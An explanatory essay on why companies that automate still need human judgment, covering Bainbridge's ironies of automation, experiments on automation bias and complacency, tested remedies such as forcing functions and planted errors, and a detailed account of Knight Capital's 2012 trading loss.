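# Why companies that automate heavily still need human judgment: evidence from automation failures

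## What automation leaves for people to do

Automation is the use of machines, today mostly software, for work that people used to do. In an office, that work is often deciding whether to pay an invoice, grant a loan, refund a customer or shortlist an applicant. Software that makes or recommends such decisions is called an automated decision system. Companies adopt these systems because software is usually cheaper and faster than staff and treats cases consistently, but they rarely replace people entirely. People still choose what the system will handle, review its results, deal with the cases it cannot process and occasionally switch it off. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have debated for over forty years how well people can do this remaining work.

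### Advising, acting unless stopped, acting alone

In an accounts office that pays suppliers, the software might only advise, recommending whether to pay or query each invoice and leaving the decision to a clerk. It might act unless stopped, paying the day's invoices at four o'clock unless a clerk notices something odd and holds a payment before then. Or it might act alone, paying every invoice under $500 on arrival, with nobody checking until the monthly accounts.

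The first two arrangements both have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, what the machine does. In both, a clerk who replaces or changes the software's output is said to override it. When the clerk is away, no supplier gets paid if the software only advises, but software that acts unless stopped pays all of them, along with anyone who sent in a fake invoice.

A company can choose among these arrangements whatever the quality of its software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with little or no approval between steps. In the paper's example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. An operator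 plans the work while the agent suggests search queries. A collaborator splits the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant comments while the agent plans and works, and may have no way to take control. The approver and observer roles give the agent still more autonomy.

Users also change how they supervise automation as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to intervening when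 something goes wrong. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic then announced that an automated check of each action would replace the user's approval as the default, after users had approved 97% of the prompts.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what happens to the people who stay after automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants run from a control room, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect.

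She argues that designers see operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they try to design them out of the system. But designers also make mistakes, which cause operating problems, and they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for any of them. The two most important are checking that the machine works and taking over when it does not.

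Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a screen may now be a beginner, and cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Knowledge of the plant also decays, because people remember what they use and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Researchers now use the term "deskilling" for this loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken over part of it.

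The operator also lacks a picture of what is going on. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Since something is probably wrong with the process by then, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Monitoring an automated plant is also difficult. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. If a plant adds an alarm, somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating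 for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. Where the rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster and to more variables than any person can follow, so nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She ended up recommending the most spending on operator training for the most successful systems, which hardly ever need an operator. That spending is hard to justify in the budget of a project meant to save on operators.

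Bainbridge still saw a need for automation. She wanted plants to shut down automatically where a shutdown is simple and cheap, and automatic systems to fail obviously. She also wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or else practice on a simulator. She thought failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response. The studies she drew on had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with the autopilot. In another, a computer aid made results worse because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

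Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same reasoning applies to AI agents, though it is fair to doubt this because an accounts office is very different from a chemical plant. The user of an agent has to pursue a goal while supervising the agent, which produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. After enough approval requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The paper is a position paper that gathers other people's findings, some of them users' own accounts, so it makes the claim plausible but doesn't measure whether it holds.

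Bainbridge describes designers who automate what is easy to specify and leave people the hard tasks, and this part of her account needs changing for leading AI systems. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems' abilities as "jagged": they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. The tasks left to people can therefore include easy ones that no one expected the system to fail, and a reviewer who concentrates on the difficult cases may miss those errors.

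Some researchers conclude that partial automation is the worst choice. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose a "cliff-edge" rule, under which people stay in active control until the machine can take over the whole task, then hand it over completely. The rule is meant for complex, dangerous work such as driving, and they exempt machines such as dishwashers. It has less force for much office work, which falls between the two, because a company can usually recover a wrong payment but cannot undo a crash.

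### Too much reliance and too little

Bainbridge's operator errs by relying on the machine, but people also err by ignoring it. Most later work describes both errors in terms that Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people around it, so that their jobs become by-products of the machine. Bainbridge described the same problem as leaving operators an arbitrary collection of tasks. Abuse can lead operators into misuse and disuse, so a failure that a company blames on the employee at the screen may have started with its designers or managers.

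*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit of automation.

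Disuse often has a reasonable cause. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of it to false alarms, which are common when designers don't account for how rare the problem is. Suppose 10 of an office's 10,000 monthly invoices are fraudulent, and its software flags nine of them along with 2% of the honest ones. The clerk receives about 209 warnings a month, and 200 of them are false. A clerk who dismisses every warning will be right about 96% of the time but will let through all the fraud.

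Two more terms describe ways people rely too much on automation. Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely than its actual error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. A clerk who used to read every queued payment, but just scrolls to the bottom now that the software has gone six months without a mistake, may be complacent. If the software errs only once in a million payments, though, scrolling is reasonable. One missed error is not enough to tell whether the clerk was complacent or was checking as closely as the error rate warranted.

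Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than other available evidence. It causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a clerk pays the same bill twice because it arrived under two different numbers and the software raised no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the software marks a supplier's new bank account as verified, and the clerk sends money to it even though the supplier had called that morning to tell the clerk that its account had not changed.

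*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Complacency appeared when people had other tasks competing for their attention, as most office workers do, and simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the review's findings suggest that awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

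### Four jobs that share a name

When people say that a process needs human judgment, they may mean any of four jobs. The first is choosing what to automate. A manager who lets software pay invoices under $500 and keeps the rest for staff usually has weeks to decide and no screen to watch. The second is checking single outputs, as a clerk does when approving a payment, and the findings on vigilance and bias apply most strongly here. The third is handling exceptions, such as an invoice in a currency that the software cannot process and passes on to staff. They don't have to spot the problem themselves, but they need to know how to deal with it, which is the skill that Bainbridge expected to fade. The fourth is stopping the system. An employee who sees that every payment is going out twice needs the authority to halt the run and some idea of the effects of stopping it partway.

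Article 14 makes some of the same distinctions. It separately lists the abilities to monitor a system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular situation, and bring the whole system to a safe stop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles, of which correcting errors is only one. Others include providing accountability, protecting dignity and deliberately slowing decisions. A bank might have good reason to keep a loan officer so that a rejected applicant has a person to hold responsible, even if the officer never improved a decision.

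Evidence about one of these jobs transfers poorly to the others. For example, research in which statistical formulas predict better than experts is evidence against having clerks second-guess individual outputs, but it has little bearing on who should be able to halt a payment run. A company can also do one job well and another badly, such as when it has careful reviewers but no one with the power to stop anything.

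### What a case of failure can prove

Much of what the public knows about automation inside companies comes from failures. Payment software that works for ten years leads to no inquiries or headlines. Bainbridge encountered this problem with designers' errors. People who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because some types of error may be more likely to be recorded than others. A collection of failures therefore cannot show how often automation fails. If twenty companies cut their reviewers and lost money, one would still need to know how many cut them and lost nothing, and how many kept them and lost money anyway. The unreported cases also include some that would support the value of human judgment, such as a clerk stopping a bad payment.

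Hindsight distorts how people judge the cases that do come to light. After a fraud, investigators pull one warning out of the month's 209, and it looks unmistakable to them, but the clerk saw it among 200 false ones. Young and Stanton observe that when people come to rely on nearly perfect automation and are then unprepared to take over, they typically get the blame.

An automation failure shows that people were needed only if they would have done better, which is the hardest thing to establish. Young and Stanton discuss this problem in driving. They cite the design researcher Don Norman's argument that society should adopt imperfect automated cars early because they would have fewer accidents than distracted drivers, as well as models in which even slightly safer cars save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such figures may leave out how much worse people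 drive once a machine does part of the driving, though both sides are predicting conditions that nobody has observed.

For a company, the equivalent question is what its staff would have done with the same cases, at the same volume and in the same time. The error rate from before the software was introduced, or the results of a competitor that kept its reviewers, can sometimes provide evidence. A record that an employee noticed the fault and objected before the damage is better evidence, because it can't be a product of hindsight. It is weaker if the same employee objected to many other things that turned out fine. Even without an error rate or a comparison, a single well-documented case in which a person reviewed the output and missed the error can refute the assumption that a person in the loop will catch it.

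## Experiments on people who monitor machines

Experimenters can give two groups the same events and let only one group use the machine, a comparison that a company can't make after its software fails. Psychologists have run such experiments on monitoring since the early 1990s. NASA supported several of the first ones, so the tasks resemble cockpit work, although many of the participants were students.

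### Watching a machine while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants, who flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

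After about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, while people whose automation varied in reliability caught roughly four-fifths. High reliability alone cannot explain the lapse, because some people in the constant group had a machine that was consistently poor. People in that group apparently stopped looking because the machine's behavior never changed.

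When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, and the machine's reliability made no difference. So participants were able to monitor the machine, but other work interfered. A company that asks a clerk to review payments between phone calls recreates the conditions under which monitoring failed. A clerk who only reviews payments may still run into the limits on vigilance that Bainbridge described, because a working day is much longer than the half hour participants spent at the simulator.

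The automation in that experiment failed often, while most commercial software rarely fails. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested a single failure in a half-hour session. Fewer people noticed the failure when they had other tasks, and fewer noticed it late in the session than early on. Each participant provided only one hit or miss, so this kind of experiment gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect. The safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash in Tempe had a similar task, but with a far longer wait before the failure.

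### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. The participants were 80 undergraduates earning course credit, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also described them as student volunteers, though later papers sometimes describe them as pilots.

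The students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

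| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka reports most of the averages here directly, and the rest are calculated by subtraction. People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag (omission errors), while people without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided group also followed an average of 65% of the aid's wrong instructions (commission errors), although the correct information was on the same screen. All but one of the aided students followed at least one wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

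The aided group still did better overall. It gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The aid was therefore worth having unless an error it caused did nearly twice as much harm as an ordinary miss. A payments office could easily make fewer mistakes with the software and still lose more money, because sending $50,000 to a fraudster is much worse than missing an early-payment discount.

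The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They made more errors if they believed that it improved their accuracy or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. Telling staff that the software is fallible may therefore achieve little, since these students already thought the aid was less reliable than it was.

### Where attention goes

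In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. In the flight simulator, operators who neglect the joystick see the aircraft drift at once, but neglecting a gauge usually has no consequence because the automation is usually right. Operators therefore shift their attention to the joystick, and each period without a problem makes them less likely to check the gauge again. The size of this shift depends on the person, the workload, and how reliable and consistent the machine is.

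People can also make a commission error after looking at the evidence. They may check only part of it, decide that the machine is more likely to be right than the evidence that contradicts it, or look straight at the evidence without taking it in, as a driver can look at a cyclist and pull out anyway. An audit log may record that a clerk opened a supplier's file, but not whether the clerk absorbed its contents.

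Experts are also susceptible, as the review found. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target. They could choose to automate the sorting. Only 35% of students did so under normal conditions and 50% under a heavy workload, and the share did not fall after the automation failed. When Riley tested pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure.

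Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits in simulated flights where they could make two kinds of error: missing problems that the computer did not report, and following its wrong advice. When the pilots explained their decisions afterward, they tended to recall cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. A company that investigates a failure by asking the reviewer what was on the screen may therefore get a false account. Wrong computer advice has also misled radiologists at every level of experience.

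A possible explanation is that expertise improves how well people interpret evidence more than how often they check it. An experienced clerk would recognize a forged invoice faster than a new clerk would, but only after opening it. Temperament may matter too. Gawron cites an experiment in which 40 students first completed a questionnaire on their tendency toward complacency. Those who scored high were worse at monitoring and more prone to boredom. The sample is too small to justify selecting staff with such a questionnaire.

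### When looking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time. The best rate of checking depends on how often the machine fails, how serious a missed failure would be and how much effort each check takes. A person who checks at that rate will still miss faults that come and go between checks. In their view, people are complacent only if they check less often than that, and too skeptical if they check more often.

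The fraud software from the previous section shows how low that rate can be. It left one fraudulent invoice among about 9,800 unflagged ones. A clerk who spent three minutes on each would need about 490 hours to read them all, which would cost about $19,600 at $40 an hour. If the fraud would cost less than that, skipping the unflagged invoices is the right policy, and a clerk who misses the fraud by following it has not made a mistake.

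Researchers responded by measuring how much people checked. In a simulated process-control task, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 participants an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones participants opened. Participants opened too few, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. This answers part of the objection, because it shows insufficient checking without inferring it from a miss. But fully verifying each diagnosis may not be optimal if the readings take time and the aid is rarely wrong.

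Skitka's experiment with students provides better evidence against the objection. If the aided students had watched the gauges less in order to fly better, their joystick scores should have improved. But they tracked the target no better than the unaided group and found the work just as hard. Since they missed more and gained nothing measurable elsewhere, their behavior was probably worse than optimal, at least on a task where checking the gauges took only a glance.

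Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and so can lead to the wrong remedy. When an alerting system stays silent, people can miss problems for several reasons, and training or new procedures do not address all of them. For example, a reminder might help a clerk who skips unflagged invoices out of boredom, but a clerk who skips them because 400 are waiting needs fewer invoices.

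### Better machines can make monitoring worse

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a task the machine performed, from gathering information through interpreting it to choosing and carrying out an action. With more automation, people did better in normal operation and had less work, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. The losses were greatest when the machine went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them.

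An accounts office crosses that line when its software goes from highlighting mismatches between invoices and orders to recommending whether to pay. The clerk might see the same invoice either way, but no longer has to work out what the mismatch means. There were only eighteen experiments, mostly in laboratories, so where the line falls is less certain than the general trade-off.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied whether they received AI recommendations and how good those recommendations were. Recruiters with the better AI assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse AI. The recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé, were less likely to simply accept the recommended candidate, and improved as they learned how to work with the system. Experienced recruiters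 accounted for most of the difference.

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that recruiters put in less effort as the AI improves because careful work adds less. A more accurate system is still better if the software will decide alone. But companies that buy good software and still count on an attentive person to correct it may pay for both and get little from the person. This is one experiment with one kind of task, and lost effort might outweigh a small gap in AI quality more easily than a large one.

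### Automation bias with current AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, 2025) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while labeling data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they viewed AI more favorably. Many companies add such extra work to their approval screens, where accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason. People who approve the actions of AI agents often face the same imbalance.

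Working with a chatbot can also change what the reviewer thinks. The Safety Report cites a study of people who wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved toward those the model suggested. A manager who drafts a hiring recommendation with AI and then checks it may no longer have an independent view to check it against.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each assessed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The suggestions available to one group were error-free, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into those available to the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group offered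 flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician.

In the trial, 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the tool were not enough to protect physicians from errors in ChatGPT's advice. The trial did not compare physicians with and without AI, so it cannot show whether access to ChatGPT helped or harmed them overall. The researchers also chose the errors, and ChatGPT's natural mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

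Some evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. These workers often made decisions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without evidence of the bias all used experts on tasks that fit their jobs. Studies that did find the bias under similar conditions found a much weaker effect.

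The survey suggests that many earlier participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. This is plausible, although the pilots and physicians above show that expertise and a relevant task do not remove the problem. A company also cannot assume that its reviewers resemble the experts in those studies. An employee who approves hundreds of outputs a day and never learns which were wrong may be more like the Mechanical Turk workers.

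### Remedies that researchers have tested

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say the conditions for effective human oversight "are yet to be understood". They distinguish between oversight that catches errors and oversight that makes the person and the AI together better than either alone. Most of the experiments below test only whether people catch more errors or follow fewer of them. A reviewer could pass that test by rejecting nearly every output, including the good ones.

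Bahner and colleagues let some participants see a diagnostic aid make wrong diagnoses during training, and only told the others that it could fail. Those who saw failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. One failure also tends to affect people's behavior more than a run of correct outputs does. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts once the machine has worked well for months. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a related remedy by temporarily returning an automated task to manual control. People caught more failures after the automation resumed, which supports Bainbridge's advice to let operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift.

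The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills" as a suggestion, not a proven remedy. In these drills, a company periodically plants bad AI output to test whether employees notice it. The closest experimental evidence comes from visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find objects in images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterward.

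Planted errors work on the same principle, by making what people are looking for less rare. In the example above, a company would have to add about 100 fake frauds a month to the unflagged invoices to bring fraud up to one invoice in a hundred, and it would need to be certain that nobody paid the fake invoices. Even if planted errors don't make anyone more attentive, the company knows how many it planted, so it can measure how many its reviewers catch.

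**Warnings about the bias.** Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared three kinds of training in another simulated flight task, with 144 students. They told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions and a second that it had to. They told a third group that it had to verify them and also taught it about omission and commission errors. On average, the third group followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for the first. Telling students that they had to verify had no reliable effect on its own, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. None of the training reduced omission errors.

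This partly contradicts Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A drop of about a third is substantial, but people still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check. When the system gives no alert, even someone who knows about omission errors must remember to look at the gauges unprompted.

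**A second person.** The same experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better on either kind of error. Skitka had suggested that two people have twice as many chances to spot a problem but often put in less effort when they share responsibility. The second student also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, as a stand-in for a copilot's other duties. The result therefore applies more to a busy colleague looking at the same screen than to a reviewer with free time who judges the case without seeing the machine's answer. In many companies, though, a busy colleague provides the second signature on a payment.

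**Accountability.** When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for how they used the automation, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) reported a clearer benefit among students. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors.

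Pilots already answer for the safety of a flight, so an experimenter may add little to the responsibility they feel. If so, accountability might help most where reviewers currently have none. Accountable reviewers also need the means to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A clerk who has 20 seconds per payment and will be blamed for any fraud is in that position.

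Some researchers ask people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before accepting advice. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), these features reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found the same in an experiment with 199 participants, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. Deciding first is also expensive, because a person still does the whole task and the company loses much of the saving from automation. It could still make sense for a random sample of cases, or for payments above a certain amount.

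*Trusting the Tool* notes that explaining an AI's advice can increase people's over-reliance on it. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easy compared with solving the task alone. A clerk can check little in a fluent paragraph on why a supplier is trustworthy, but can verify a change to the supplier's bank account with a phone call if the display shows the old and new account numbers, the date of the change and the name of the person who requested it.

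**Showing which outputs to doubt.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial from June 2026, tested a remedy for the problem in the earlier physician trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating derived from three language models of different families. These physicians scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations.

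The signals directed the physicians' attention to the cases that needed it, which Skitka's students failed to do for themselves. But the physicians got both the benchmark figure and the case ratings, so the trial cannot show which of the two helped. The ratings are also automated, so if the three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has one more reason to accept it.

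## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading

On the morning of August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in Jersey City, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered. The firm lost over $460 million. Knight's staff noticed the failure almost at once, unlike many participants in the monitoring experiments, who never noticed the machine's failures. But the staff could not tell what was causing the problem and had no rule for when to stop trading, and one of their attempted fixes made it worse.

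The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### Old code on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, received orders from Knight's other systems and sent them to exchanges, splitting them where necessary. A "parent" order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten "child" orders for 100 each. The software had to count the shares already traded so that it would stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

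Power Peg, an old function in the router, had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if anything had activated it, but nothing did for seven years.

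In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Regulators had approved it only a month earlier, and it was one of 35 changes the exchange had made to its trading rules so far that year, according to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012). Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines which function the router runs. Reusing the flag was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server.

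Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes the mistake to an installation script that failed silently when connections dropped, but the SEC's order mentions no such script.

### From 212 orders to four million trades

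When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. Any clerk would know to stop buying once an order was full but could not check for that at such a speed.

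Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its own trading had moved many of the prices. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous day's close to more than $14, according to Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* reports that the exchange canceled trades in only six of the 140 securities it reviewed. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million and later reported $461.1 million. To survive, it raised $400 million from investors, who received most of the company in return.

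### What Knight's staff saw and did

The first sign was a series of emails that an internal system sent to a group of employees before the market opened. They began at about 8:01, when the router started processing a separate set of orders meant for early trading. The emails named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the 9:30 opening.

The SEC found that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and that employees generally did not review such messages when they arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless calls them "automated alerts", which suggests that staff ignored an alarm. Even an employee who opened one of the emails might have found the word "disabled" reassuring, unless they knew that Power Peg should no longer have been on the server. Still, dozens of error messages about a router Knight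 had just updated might have prompted someone to ask about them. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the fault after the market opened either.

When trading began, senior staff saw on PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk, that a large position was building up in an account for trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. PMON showed trades only after they had happened. It raised no alerts about the firm's exposure and relied entirely on people to spot a problem. It also did not display the limits for each account, so staff had to know them already. When trading was heavy it lagged, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new position came from.

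The exchange also noticed, and its chief executive said it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*). A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts the first call at about 9:35. Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to locate the problem, and the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

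Knight's engineers were looking for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. Bloomberg News reported that they searched eight sets of software before finding it. At some point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had started the day the new code went into use, and going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update. But the new code had kept the flag from activating Power Peg on those servers, so once it was gone, incoming orders activated Power Peg there as well.

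The SEC does not say when the engineers made this repair or how much of the loss it caused. The repair still counts against one remedy that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, automated rollback, in which software restores the previous version by itself. At Knight, automated rollback could have made the engineers' mistake sooner.

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes another trading firm where someone fixing the error behind one out-of-control algorithm introduced a bug that caused a second. The study drew on interviews with more than 30 vendors and market professionals. Two-thirds of the firms in the study that traded with their own money, and every exchange, had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. Such faults were therefore common, and Knight's was probably unusual because of how long it ran.

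### Stopping before finding the cause

*Flying by the seat of their pants*, which applies Bainbridge's ironies of automation to high-frequency trading, notes that people are still expected to step in, diagnose and fix the problem. Knight's staff tried to do this while the router was running. They could have disconnected it without knowing what was wrong, but Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to do so.

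Disconnecting the router when the exchange called at about 9:35 would have cut 45 minutes of trading to about five. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute, so this might have limited the loss to around $50 million. The loss would probably have been even lower, because the trading built up gradually. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that volume on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute, had more than doubled by the third, and peaked at 9:58.

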